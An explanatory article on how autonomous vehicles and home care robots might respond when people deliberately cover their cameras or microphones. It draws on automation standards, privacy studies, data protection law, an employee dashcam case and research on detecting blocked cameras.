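# How an autonomous system should behave when users deliberately blind its sensors

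## What does it mean to blind a system's sensors, and what can the system do about it?

Self-steering cars, driverless taxis and home robots depend on cameras, microphones and other sensors. People sometimes block these sensors on purpose with tape, cloth or a hand, often for good reasons such as privacy. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whether the machine will then stop working, work with fewer functions, notify someone, or carry on as before.

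People blind sensors in very different situations. A driver tapes over the small camera above the rear-view mirror, then switches on the feature that steers the car and holds its speed. A passenger alone in a robotaxi, a taxi with no driver, hangs a scarf over the ceiling camera. An older woman about to undress drapes a towel over the lens of her care robot, a machine that fetches things for her and watches for falls. The care robot is an invented example, but carmakers already publish instructions relevant to the other two cases. Tesla's *Cabin Camera*, a page of the Model 3 manual, says to keep the lens clean and free of obstructions. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), for passengers in a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, forbids them to block or obscure the cabin camera.

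An *occlusion* is anything that blocks a sensor's view or hearing, such as mud, or condensation inside a camera housing. It is *deliberate* when a person causes it knowingly, for whatever reason. The term covers both the woman with the towel and a driver who wants to read messages unobserved, and it does not imply wrongdoing.

### Sensors for moving and sensors for watching people

A *perception sensor* is a sensor the system needs to move or act safely. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0003* (2025), a filing with the California regulator that licenses robotaxi services, lists the ones on the company's cars: cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and outside microphones that detect emergency vehicle sirens. Together they have a range of about three football fields, day and night.

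A *monitoring sensor* watches people. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), the company may use its cabin cameras to check that cars are clean, find lost items, help in an emergency, check that riders follow the rules and improve its products, none of which involves steering the car.

Tape over an outside lens removes information that the car uses to drive, while tape over the cabin lens doesn't affect the driving but prevents the company from seeing a passenger who has fainted or left a phone on the seat. Waymo's rules tell riders not to touch sensors or cameras on the outside of the car but don't mention covering the ones inside, whereas Tesla's guide singles out the inside camera.

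Monitoring sensors, like perception sensors, can matter for safety, depending on how much the system relies on the person being monitored. In cars, that reliance varies with the level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016, sets out six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full driving automation at Level 5. The car with tape over its cabin camera is at Level 2, *partial driving automation*. SAE Update (2022) describes a Level 2 system as one that continuously controls speed and steering under certain conditions, typically free-flowing traffic on motorway-type roads in fair weather. The driver handles everything else and supervises the system.

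In such a car, the human driver is part of the safety design. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman writes that safety depends entirely on the driver's ability to intervene effectively when needed, which he calls easier said than done. A *driver monitoring system*, usually built around a camera that faces the driver, checks whether the driver is ready to intervene. Taping over that camera doesn't affect the steering, but it stops the system from checking the driver, who is the car's only backup.

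Waymo's robotaxis, by contrast, perform the entire driving task without a human driver, but only within a defined area and set of conditions. That limit makes them Level 4 under J3016, one level below full automation. Nobody in the cabin supervises the driving, so the system has no driver's attention to check. Tesla sells both supervised and driverless rides. Its *FSD Supervised Rideshare Terms of Service* describe the company's Level 2 vehicles as not autonomous and in need of active driver supervision, while the Cybercab gives passengers no means of supervising.

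Cabin cameras also differ in where their pictures go. Tesla states that images and video from the Model 3's cabin camera stay inside the car, so taping over it disables an automatic reminder to watch the road. Waymo, a robotaxi operator, records video inside the vehicle during trips. The *Rider Manual* (2025) from Zoox, another robotaxi operator, warns riders that the camera records at all times and that support staff follow live audio and video from the cabin as needed. Covering that camera interrupts the recording and also blocks the view of staff who might have sent help.

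The same sensor can both guide a car and monitor people. Transport Canada's *Driver monitoring* describes systems that use cameras to compare the car's position with the road markings and treat a large amount of drift as a sign of a tired driver. If the same camera also guides lane-keeping, it is used both to steer the car and to assess the driver. A robotaxi's driving cameras can also be used for surveillance. NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) recounts a hit-and-run investigation in Los Angeles in which video from a passing Waymo reportedly helped the police.

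The care robot is probably the hardest case of this sort. A small household machine may well have one main camera, which it uses both to avoid furniture and to notice when someone has fallen. The woman with the towel wants to stop being watched for ten minutes, but she can't do that without also blocking the robot's view of the floor.

### Who covers the sensor, and whom it protects

The person who blinds a sensor is often not the person it protects, or at least not the only one. An owner who blinds the driver monitoring in a private car accepts some risk but also imposes some on passengers and people in other cars, who know nothing about it. An employee may cover a camera that an employer fitted to a delivery van. The camera protects other road users and the employer's money, but the employee may see it mainly as workplace surveillance.

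A robotaxi's cabin camera partly serves the passenger, since it may help get them an ambulance. It also serves the company and the next rider, who wants a clean seat. In an interview with NPR, the security expert Bruce Schneier compares the camera to a human taxi driver glancing in the mirror, and gives the example of a car that comes back with its cushions slashed.

When a patient or an older person at home covers a robot's sensor, they mostly give up their own protection. Using the towel therefore seems more like a private decision than using the tape, although relatives and nurses may also be relying on the robot.

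Bystanders are easy to forget because they never agreed to use the system. During protests in Los Angeles in 2025, demonstrators vandalized Waymo cars, apparently out of anger that police could use the cars' video, though NPR notes that there is no evidence that police had done so. Suppose a bystander with the same worry puts a sticker over an outside camera instead of damaging the car. The bystander is objecting to being filmed, but the passengers and whoever steps into the road at the next junction depend on that camera.

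### Four responses, and a question that can come first

The system can **refuse** the task, either by not starting it or by ending it if it is already under way. For example, when Waymo's cars detect that someone has manipulated their external sensors, they come to a safe stop, or remain stopped, until it is safe to proceed.

A parked car can refuse to drive by staying where it is, but a moving car has to reach a safer state, which engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. SAE defines this as a condition to which a user or an automated driving system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) repeats that definition. Reaching this condition usually means stopping, but some stops are safer than others. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022)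 gives the example of a car that hits a deer and loses critical sensors. The car can no longer tell whether the way to the hard shoulder is clear, so it stops in its lane with its flashers on and calls for help.

The Stanford article proposes two terms for this situation. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the best the damaged system can achieve, here a stop in the lane. The *expected* minimal risk condition is what a fully working system should have achieved on that road in that vehicle, here a stop on the shoulder. The gap between them is a failure of the automated system, even if nobody is to blame. The proposal is meant to preserve the distinction between levels of automation, because if any stop a system could manage counted as a minimal risk condition, a feature that could only stop in its own lane would qualify as Level 4.

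Tape on the outside cameras, like the deer, may take away the sensors the car needs to stop somewhere sensible. This is a reason to detect a cover before departure if at all possible.

At Levels 4 and 5, the automated system must bring the car to safety, while at Level 3 and below the human driver must do it. A Level 2 system that refuses to continue mid-journey therefore returns the driving to the person who taped over its sensor.

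The term comes from driving and needs some adapting for a care robot. A robot that freezes in a doorway, or while someone is leaning on it, has stopped without reaching a low-risk state. Before stopping, it might have to put down a hot drink and move aside while a towel covers its lens.

A system that loses a sensor can keep going in a **degraded mode**, a defined way of working with fewer functions or tighter limits. Tesla explains in an owner's manual that when condensation blocks a camera, the car may display an alert and temporarily restrict some or all features of Autopilot, its driver-assistance package, until the view clears. Waymo's cars drive more slowly as fog thickens for similar reasons, although in fog the sensors still work and only the view is worse.

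The word "defined" is important because it means somebody has worked out beforehand which functions need which sensor. Without that work, a machine that keeps running on its remaining sensors is only operating badly.

**Alert.** The system notifies someone who can act. This may be the user, through a chime or an on-screen message, or someone elsewhere, such as a support agent, a relative, an employer or the police. Unlike a chime heard only in the room, a message to a company or a relative reveals something about the person who covered the sensor.

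A system can also alert people through a timed series of increasingly strong responses, called an *escalation*. Transport Canada describes driver monitoring systems that begin with sounds and visual warnings, then vibrate the seat or pulse the brakes if the driver does not respond. This example concerns inattentive drivers, but a designer could use the same pattern for a covered lens.

The system can **continue** with all its functions. In 2021, Consumer Reports tested the cabin cameras that Tesla had recently activated for driver monitoring and found that drivers could still turn on Autopilot with the camera blocked, according to InsideEVs.

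Continuing to operate is the only response that can happen by accident. A system may continue because its designers decided it could do without the covered sensor, or because it never detected the cover, and a passenger can't tell which. The same doubt applies to perception sensors. InsideEVs' *Watch Tesla Autopilot Tested With Tape Covering Cameras* describes how Brian Jenkins, a Model S owner, taped over Autopilot cameras to see how the car would cope. The writer found it reassuring that a car could rely on its other cameras if rain or debris blocked one, but was less sure that drivers would always want it to.

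Before any of these, the system can ask the user to uncover the sensor or confirm that the cover is intentional, then wait a set time for an answer. Zoox does something close to this with seat belts. A ride does not start until everyone has buckled up. If a rider unbuckles on the way, Zoox gets a notification and reminds the rider, and it may end the ride if the belt stays off. This is only an analogy, but the order of steps carries over easily to cameras. Asking takes a few seconds and deals with cases where somebody forgot to take down a towel.

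Real policies combine these responses. Under Waymo's rule on tampering with outside sensors, the car stops and alerts support staff, who may end the trip. The company may also take action on the rider's account or report the rider to the police. The care robot could ask the woman whether she wants the towel left where it is, pause its monitoring for falls and tell her clearly that it has done so, and keep playing the radio.

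### Covers the maker supplies and covers people improvise

A *supplied cover* is a shutter, switch or privacy mode that the maker provides so that the system can detect when it is in use. Some supplied covers block sound instead of sight. For example, Waymo records sound in the cabin only during a voice call with support, or when the rider chooses to enable the microphones. The car's software stores that setting, so it doesn't have to work out why a microphone is silent.

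An *improvised cover* is tape, cloth, a hand or anything else the maker did not provide. It sends no signal, so the system must work out from a dark or blurred picture alone whether someone has covered the lens, the lens is dirty or broken, or it is night.

The boundary depends more on wiring than on who made the object. To the software, a plastic slider that comes in the box but has no electrical contact behind it is the same as a piece of tape. When a shutter reports its position, the designers know that people will close it and can decide beforehand what the machine will still do when it is closed. The woman with the towel would probably have used a shutter like that if her robot had one.

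## Why do people cover sensors, and are they entitled to?

The woman with the towel is invented, but owners of real home cameras give the same reason. Shalawadi, Getschmann and colleagues (2024) surveyed 90 owners of indoor smart cameras for *Manual, Hybrid, and Automatic Privacy Covers for Smart Home Cameras*. Twenty-three had felt the need to cover the lens, and 14 mentioned intimate situations, such as time with a partner or running naked from the shower to get a snack. Half of the 90 kept a camera in a bedroom, a child's room or another private space, so such moments probably come up fairly often.

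Other people worry about where the pictures go. In *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots*, Windl, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) asked another 90 people what concerned them about imagined home assistants. Twenty-two brought up the internet connection, fearing that the device would pass data to its maker or to third parties. Twenty mentioned the video camera and ten mentioned hackers. A cover keeps pictures from the maker, third parties and hackers, but it cannot reliably stop a microphone, as Shalawadi and colleagues concede about their own designs.

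### How people protect themselves at home

*Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors in a Home* (Caine, Šabanović and Carter, 2012) describes an experiment that observed what people did, whereas a survey records only what they say. The researchers recruited 18 people aged 69 to 88 from a retirement community and brought them to a five-room house that Indiana University uses as a laboratory. Each participant named someone who could become their caregiver, then prepared a surprise party for that person, who was supposedly monitoring them. The nine tasks included phoning a guest, hanging a banner and putting on a "happy birthday" T-shirt. Six participants had a camera on the wall, six had a small stationary robot, and six had the same robot following them, steered by a research assistant. The robot carried a webcam in both cases.

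Four of the six people with the plain camera acted to protect their privacy, compared with one in six with each robot. The researchers had expected the moving robot to make people protect themselves most, because it was so visibly keeping watch. The methods people used included covering the lens with a painting or sticky tape, turning the robot's camera away, moving the party to another room and speaking vaguely on the phone.

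The experiment had only six people per device. Caine and colleagues pooled the two robot groups and call their difference from the camera group significant at p = 0.057, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. That figure matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.11. This is weak evidence that people hide from cameras more than from robots. The experiment does provide good evidence that some older people will block a lens when they have a secret to keep, although the experimenters supplied the secret.

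The questionnaires from the same experiment may be more useful to a designer. Participants rated their comfort with household activities before the session and again afterwards, imagining the device in their own home. Comfort fell most for sex with a partner, physical contact with a partner and taking a shower. It rose slightly, by less than a point on average, for arguing, exercising and dancing around the house. The researchers suggest that these activities can be dangerous, since an older person might fall while dancing. Someone like the woman with the towel may therefore want her robot to watch her exercise but not undress.

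Windl and colleagues got a different result on movement. Their 90 respondents read descriptions of 12 assistants, which combined four levels of mobility with three levels of ability to interact with their surroundings, and rated their concern on a 100-point slider. Concern rose with every step in mobility, from a device that stays where its owner puts it to one that can reach every floor. With the most mobile kind, one respondent wrote, "there is no safe place in the house". Both results could be right if people fear a roaming robot in the abstract but forget about it once they are busy. Three of the Indiana participants said hiding had never occurred to them, and one who had the moving robot said it was as if the robot weren't there.

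The same researchers then asked 22 people in focus groups how a robot could show that its camera, microphone or internet connection was off. The discussions produced 86 ideas. In 33, the robot physically prevents itself from sensing or connecting, for example with a shutter, while the other 53 only give a signal, such as a light. Finally, 1,720 people each read a one-sentence description of one idea and rated it. A physical cover over the camera scored best for privacy, and eight of the ten best ideas overall were physical. A robot that turns to face the wall was among the three worst for privacy. One focus-group member liked physical barriers because they work "even if we can't really trust the company". Several wanted a barrier that the robot could not remove by itself.

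Shalawadi and colleagues built three working covers for a popular indoor camera, which differ on exactly that point:

- The manual cover is a slider that moves only when somebody moves it.
- The hybrid cover drops over the lens when recording stops, and somebody has to lift it before the camera can record again.
- The automatic cover opens by motor after a countdown on a ring of lights, and anyone in the room can press a button to keep it shut.

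The 90 owners watched a short video of the camera with each cover and one of it uncovered, then answered standard questions about creepiness and trust. They found the uncovered camera the least creepy and trusted it most, scoring it 46.6 out of 60 for trust, compared with 43.6 for the manual cover, 41.2 for the hybrid and 39.8 for the automatic. Yet when they ranked the four designs, on average they put the automatic cover first and the uncovered camera last.

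The owners' reasons for having a camera explain part of this. Most had bought it for security, and some worried they would forget to open a shutter and miss a burglar. One man liked the automatic cover because he could open and close it remotely, but another ranked it last because it might open without his noticing. One participant already put a book in front of the camera and wanted a built-in cover instead.

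Only 19 of the 90 participants had played no part in buying or setting up the camera, so the sample includes few people who live with a device somebody else chose. Those who had chosen the camera sometimes dismissed other people's objections, and one said that guests who felt invaded could leave or not visit.

### Does comfort with monitoring predict conduct?

More than half of the 1,010 American drivers surveyed by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, were comfortable with different forms of driver monitoring (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023, *Consumer demand for partial driving automation and hands-free driving capability*). *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (IIHS, 2022) lists three forms: sensors in the steering wheel, a camera that tracks the driver's hands, and a camera that tracks where the driver is looking.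 The most comfortable drivers tended to say that monitoring would make them feel safer.

These answers are a poor guide to what drivers will do. Those who preferred hands-free steering accepted monitoring most readily, but some of them said the feature would give them more opportunity to do other things at the wheel. In another IIHS survey, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2022), 53% of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise said they felt comfortable letting the car drive without having to watch the road, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise watches the driver with a camera, so people can evidently get used to the camera without accepting the reason for it. These figures concern attention to the road, so applying them to taped-over lenses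 requires a further inference.

People also protect their privacy less than their answers suggest. Caine and colleagues cite research in which people's disclosures to an online shop did not match their stated privacy preferences. Windl and colleagues warn that their respondents might give up some privacy once a real robot was making their lives easier.

Part of the trouble is probably that surveys ask about monitoring in general, whereas people cover a lens at a particular moment. A driver who is happy with the cabin camera on the motorway may still want to cover it before napping in a lay-by. To learn how often people cover sensors, researchers would have to count covered sensors in the setting they care about.

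### Leaks that make covering reasonable

Between 2019 and 2022, groups of Tesla employees privately shared videos and images from customers' car cameras on an internal messaging system, nine former employees told Reuters (*Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars*, The Star, 2023). One of them said staff could see inside people's garages, and one video apparently showed a naked man walking up to a car (Fortune, 2023). Tesla's website described the cameras as "designed from the ground up to protect your privacy". In *Letter to Tesla on vehicle camera recordings*, US senators Markey and Blumenthal asked the company why its policies and technical measures had failed to prevent the sharing.

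Both of those examples come from outward-facing cameras, so tape over the cabin camera would have prevented neither. Taping over the outside cameras would have blinded the driver-assistance system. The episode still gives owners a reason to doubt assurances they cannot check, including Tesla's statement that pictures from the cabin camera stay in the car, and to use tape, which they can check by looking at it.

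In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he extracted the security token that proved he owned his machine, and DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 machines in 24 countries. He could watch live video, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. *Thought for the week*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, adds that he could also see the devices' locations. Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of exploiting it.

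A cover would have blocked the video, though not the sound or the floor plans. It would have caused the owner almost no inconvenience while the vacuum sat on its dock, but during cleaning it could make the machine bump into chairs. Anyone who has read about these two incidents could sensibly cover a lens without having anything to hide, even though two incidents don't establish how often leaks happen.

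### What data protection law requires

Whether people may cover a sensor depends partly on whether anyone had the right to film them. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires an organisation that processes personal data, including recognisable pictures of people, to have one of six legal grounds. These include consent, performing a contract, obeying a legal duty, and pursuing a legitimate interest that the rights of the person filmed do not outweigh.

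Every legal ground for using personal data except consent covers only what is *necessary* for its purpose. A separate rule limits all personal data, even data given with consent, to what the purpose requires. For a camera, this means asking what it is for, whether it achieves that, and whether something less intrusive would do. A robotaxi company that wants to find lost phones could photograph the seat after the ride. Filming the whole ride would require a better reason, such as sending help to a passenger who faints.

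Consent has to be free, specific and informed, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. It is unlikely to be free if a company makes a service conditional on data the service does not need, or if one side has much more power than the other. European regulators therefore doubt that employees can usually consent freely to monitoring by their employer, so the employer has to find another legal ground and show that the monitoring is necessary. Where a law requires monitoring, as the EU's distraction-warning rules do in new cars, the maker does not depend on consent.

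The GDPR regulates whoever processes the images. It neither gives people an express right to block a lens nor forbids them to do so. It also does not state whether a machine must keep working after its lens is blocked. The closest it comes to addressing this is the principle that consent is not free if people cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment.

Suppose the care robot stops fetching drinks when the woman puts a towel over its camera. If it needs the camera to avoid the furniture, stopping is a consequence of how it works. If it could fetch drinks just as well with its other sensors, but the maker has it stop to discourage people from covering the camera, that looks like a penalty for withdrawing consent. The legal answer would then depend on whether the camera was a perception sensor or a monitoring sensor, and it is uncertain when one camera is both. It is also unclear whether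 covering the camera withdraws consent, since the woman may only want ten minutes alone.

### Owners, passengers, employees and patients

Owners have the strongest claim. They may cover a device for the same reason they may unplug it. But this right does not entitle them to every function of the covered device, especially when other people bear the risk. A driver who tapes over the cabin camera of a Level 2 car has a weak case for demanding that the car keep steering in traffic, though nobody has much reason to object to the tape while the car is parked.

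Owning the camera also doesn't alone determine whether other people in the house may cover it. A guest who puts a book in front of it is protecting their own privacy, and so is someone who covers a camera that an abusive partner bought to watch them.

**Passengers** have agreed to terms. Tesla's ban on blocking the Cybercab's cabin camera gives the company a contractual reason to end a ride, and a passenger who dislikes the rule can usually take another taxi. This justification for ending a ride is weaker when no other taxi is available, and it hardly applies to a friend who gets in without accepting the terms. Under the GDPR, which does not govern a ride in Los Angeles, tapping "accept" would not make unnecessary filming lawful.

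People may also accept terms without knowing there is a camera. TechSpot's *Woman discovers a hidden AI camera in her rental car* (2026) describes a customer who found that her rented Audi was recording her and giving spoken reminders about her driving. Whatever her rental contract said, she did not know about the camera when she agreed to it, so she could not have taken it into account.

**Employees** often work under a rule that forbids covering. Driver-facing cameras are now standard in many truck fleets' safety programmes (Klepper, 2026, *It's about safety, not a peep show*). One dispute over such a rule reached a US federal appeals court. Jose Ruiz drove a delivery truck for Stern Produce, an Arizona company whose manual required dashcams to stay on at all times unless the company authorised otherwise. The company had also told drivers that it would film them and they should not expect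 privacy, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *NLRB's recent move to reduce employers' ability to monitor employee productivity*.

In 2021 Ruiz parked for lunch and covered the camera that faced him. Hours later his manager texted him that covering it was against company rules, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *Enforcing policy to keep vehicle dashcam on at all times* (2024). Employment Law Worldview's *DC Circuit gives NLRB a stern warning* adds that the company never disciplined him.

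Ruiz had supported a union, which filed a complaint. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, ruled that the text gave the impression that the company was watching for union activity. The appeals court overturned that ruling in 2024, reasoning that drivers who know the company can watch them at any time, for any reason, have no grounds to assume it is targeting the union when it watches them once.

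The case was decided under union law, so it did not settle whether Ruiz had a privacy interest in eating his lunch unobserved. He seems to have had a reasonable one. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the camera system alerted the company to events such as harsh braking, long stops and trips into unauthorised residential areas, and that the company did not routinely review other footage. A camera pointed at the driver of a parked truck does little for road safety, although it may still help an employer investigate a theft or a long stop. An employer who had to show that the rule was necessary under European law would probably find it hardest to defend during lunch breaks.

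Patients and older people often live with devices that relatives installed. One woman in the Aalborg survey of camera owners had bought her camera as a baby monitor and later installed it in her mother's house because her mother is old. Even if a daughter has good reasons for installing a camera, she still needs her mother's consent. An adult who can make her own decisions has the right to decide whether to be monitored, however frail she is. If dementia has taken that ability away, someone with legal authority may have to decide for her, but if she covers the camera with a towel, she may still be expressing a wish that this person should take seriously.

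Data protection law gives the mother less help against her daughter than against a company. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, which may include the daughter checking the camera from her phone. The exemption does not cover the company that stores the video.

*Privacy at Home* (Schulz, Herstad and Holone, 2018) treats privacy as something an older person keeps negotiating with a home robot, and counts turning its sensors on and off as one of the dilemmas. The robot in its example cannot lift someone who has fallen, but it can call for help. If the person switches off its sensors, she gives up that protection. The paper notes that if she leaves them on, she may feel that she has accepted being watched in exchange for independence.

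The mother can negotiate only if she has some control over the sensors. Shalawadi and colleagues point out that people without the right app or password depend on whoever set up the device. If the daughter has the only login, the towel may be her mother's only control, which is a good reason to put a shutter on the device itself.

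## Can a system tell that it was covered on purpose, and why?

Software can often detect that something is blocking a camera. Identifying the object is much harder, and the blocked image doesn't show why somebody covered the camera. Most research on the problem concerns fixed security cameras, where engineers call any such interference *tampering*. A smaller body of work deals with dirt on car cameras. Applying either to a robotaxi cabin or a care robot is an extrapolation.

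### How software detects a blocked camera

A greyscale picture is a grid of brightness values, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. Most scenes contain many edges, where brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next, such as the outline of a seat against a window. Cloth on the lens is too close to be in focus, so the edges blur away. *A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection* (Mantini and Shah, 2023) points out that edges are also more reliable than brightness. Switching on a lamp changes nearly every pixel but leaves the outlines of the furniture where they were.

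A blank wall has few edges too, so most detectors keep a *reference*, a record of what the camera normally sees, and measure how far each new picture departs from it. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, describe a recent detector for security cameras that works like this:

1. The software measures the average brightness of each frame and the average difference between neighbouring pixels, which indicates how much detail the frame contains.
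2. It averages both measurements over the last 12 frames that it accepted as normal. These averages are the reference.
3. It suspects a cover if detail falls below 45% of the reference while average brightness shifts by between 20 and 45 levels.
4. It compares brightness across a 32-by-32 grid and drops the suspicion if most of the grid has changed but still shows clear structure, which suggests new lighting.
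5. It sends one notification, then leaves the reference alone until a normal frame arrives.

The last step keeps the software from treating the taped-over view as normal. When the researchers let it keep updating its reference with covered frames, the alarm for a lasting cover disappeared.

The third step has an upper limit because a very large change in brightness often has another cause, such as somebody turning off the lights. The tested version also requires the frame to be neither very dark nor very bright. It therefore misses a lens that goes completely black, which only a separate check for large jumps in brightness might catch.

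If the cover is already in place when the machine starts, the software has no reference to compare the image with. It then flags a possible cover if average brightness is below 15, and it can also check for an almost complete lack of detail. A car starting in an unlit garage could fail the brightness check even with nothing on its lens.

How quickly the view is blocked is another clue to whether someone did it on purpose. Mud splashes, dust and road debris commonly build up gradually on a car's lens, according to *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a set of driving pictures with artificial dirt added. Tape covers the lens within a frame or two, but a wet leaf can do the same, and a person walking past a security camera can fill most of its view for a second. Software can wait to see whether the blockage lasts, though a car on the road can't wait long when an outside camera is blocked.

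A machine with several sensors can also compare their readings. If the camera goes dark while the lidar still measures a wall five metres ahead, the problem is probably in the camera. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) explains that combining sensor data can compensate for a weak sensor without identifying which one it is or what is wrong with it. A car might therefore drive acceptably with tape on one camera and never detect the tape, unless its makers add a separate diagnostic system.

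Developers can also train a neural network on labelled pictures of clear and blocked views instead of writing rules by hand. The network can detect subtler signs, but it is limited to the kinds of cameras and places in its training pictures.

### How often detectors are right

Attarha, Shanmugi and Förster (2026), in *Poster*, compared the two approaches on 3,600 still pictures they collected outdoors over ten days. Half were normal and the rest were blurred, rotated or obstructed. A set of rules, with eight normal pictures as its reference, classified 90.5% of the test pictures correctly. A neural network trained on 2,400 pictures classified 99.75% correctly. Their figures imply that the rules flagged about one normal picture in ten as faulty, and the network about one in 600. But if somebody moves the camera, the network needs a new collection of pictures, including faulty ones. That would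 be a serious drawback for a robot, whose view changes whenever it enters another room.

Ma and colleagues tested their detector on short video clips to which they had added artificial changes. It caught 94% of the covers and raised false alarms on 4% of the untouched clips and 10% of those where only the lighting changed. A cruder method, which measured how much each frame differed from a clean one, caught 99% of the covers but raised false alarms on 31% of the untouched clips and every clip with a lighting change. On a harder set of clips, the researchers found settings that caught 92.5% of covers with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, but they chose those settings using the same clips, so results on new footage would probably be worse.

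The detector did far worse on a public collection of surveillance video recorded over several days, with artificial covering, blurring and camera movement. It flagged less than 3% of the altered frames and 4 to 5% of the normal ones. Most of the alterations were of kinds it was not designed to catch. Only a handful of the covering events fell within its design limits, and it detected two-thirds of those.

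The same researchers adapted a neural network to one of that collection's two cameras. On later footage from that camera, the network detected 89% of the altered frames with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. On the other camera, no setting detected any altered frames without exceeding that rate. A carmaker could reduce this problem by fitting the same camera in the same position in every car, but a maker of home robots has no control over the rooms they work in.

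The detector raised no false alarms in about nine hours of ordinary public footage, but that sample is too small to rule out one every three hours, or eight a day for each camera. Ma and colleagues note that no public collection contains continuous video of people physically covering a camera. The published figures therefore come mostly from digitally simulated covers, and results with a real towel may differ.

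Research on dirty car cameras looks at how much of the picture is still usable, rather than whether someone covered the lens on purpose. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, trained networks to label every pixel as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. Their best network in the main comparison was 94.0% accurate, against 87.4% for an earlier method that labelled small tiles of the picture. The comparison is rough because the earlier method used 76,448 pictures, of which only 5,000 are public.

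The researchers also found faults in the public pictures. Frames from the same short sequence appeared in both the training and test folders, so a network could score well by recognising scenes from training. They made a new split to fix this. Another 685 pictures had plainly wrong labels, and about 1,375 had inconsistent ones. Even a network with a perfect score could identify only which parts of the car's view were lost, because mud and leaves are both labelled opaque, and tape presumably would be too.

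### Causes that look alike

Nissan's 2025 owner's manual for the Leaf, an electric car, lists the conditions that trigger the same message, that monitoring is unavailable because the camera cannot detect a face. They include sunlight on the camera or the driver, an object between the camera and the driver, a passenger leaning across, a hand in front of the face and an awkward posture. Monitoring resumes automatically when the condition ends. Nissan sensibly worded the message without blaming the driver, since it has so many innocent causes.

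Such interruptions are routine. Light inside a car changes quickly, and hands and faces are often hidden from the camera, according to *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025). Sunglasses can also hide the driver's eyes even when the lens is clear and the rest of the cabin is in full view, so the driver monitoring system may lose the information it needs most.

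Strong glare can wash out edges much as a white cloth does, and a broken camera may produce the same black frame as one covered with tape. Mantini and Shah sort tampering into covering, defocusing and moving the camera, and give both natural and human causes for each. Dust or foliage can cover the lens, the camera can fail to refocus when it switches between day and night modes, and wind can turn the camera.

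Some papers don't distinguish accidental obstruction from deliberate obstruction. *Comparative study and enhancement of Camera Tampering Detection algorithms* (2016) defines obstruction of a camera as "a malicious action". A detector built on that definition would label accidental obstructions, such as a leaf covering the lens, as attacks.

### What a switch adds

Ma and colleagues' detector already uses a hardware signal to identify one harmless change. Many security cameras move an infrared filter when they switch between day and night, which alters the whole picture at once. The camera can report the switch to the software, which then ignores the sudden change in brightness.

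A supplied shutter with a position switch could work the same way. If the switch reports that the shutter is closed and the picture is dark, the shutter explains the darkness. If the switch reports that the shutter is open and the picture is still dark, the cause may be dirt, a fault or an improvised cover, and the software has to guess which. If the switch reports that the shutter is closed but the camera shows a clear picture of the room, the shutter or its switch has failed. The system should then warn the user promptly, because someone may be undressing in front of a camera they believe is covered.

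The switch does not show who closed the shutter or why. A cleaner may have knocked it shut, or a visitor may have closed it without telling the owner.

### From a blocked view to a motive

A system that reacts to a covered camera may be relying on any of three conclusions:

- Something is blocking the view.
- A person put it there knowingly.
- That person means harm.

The evidence discussed so far mostly supports the conclusion that a sensor is covered. As evidence that someone covered it on purpose, the last clear frames may show a hand coming towards the lens, or a seat sensor may show that somebody is in the cabin. Neither is conclusive, because a rider can hang a wet coat in front of a camera without noticing the camera. Asking the rider would usually settle the question better than further image analysis.

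The picture does not support the third conclusion. Ma and colleagues describe their detector's output as a signal for maintenance, "not evidence about people, behavior, or intent". They were writing about surveillance cameras, where sabotage is a real concern, and their warning applies even more strongly in a bedroom. To infer harm from a covered camera, an operator would need to know how common harm is, and how often harmful and harmless people cover the camera.

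### How strongly covering points to wrongdoing

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a robotaxi company provides 100,000 rides, 100 of which involve serious wrongdoing, such as an assault. Wrongdoers cover the cabin camera on 30% of those rides, and passengers cover it on 1% of the rest.

Wrongdoers are therefore 30 times as likely to cover the camera, but about 97 of every 100 people who covered it did nothing seriously wrong. The camera was covered in 30% of the 100 rides with wrongdoing, or 30 rides, and in 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 rides. So a covering raises the probability of wrongdoing from 0.1% to 30 in 1,029, or 2.9%. The camera stayed uncovered in the other 70 rides with wrongdoing, so watching for coverings would miss most of it.

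These figures assume that the company detects every cover and never raises a false alarm. Suppose its detector catches 92.5% of covers and wrongly flags 2.5% of uncovered rides, the rates Ma and colleagues obtained on artificial security-camera clips. It would flag about 3,430 rides. More than 70% of those would have no cover, and fewer than 1% would involve wrongdoing. A robotaxi detector might do much better, but even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when nearly every ride is uncovered.

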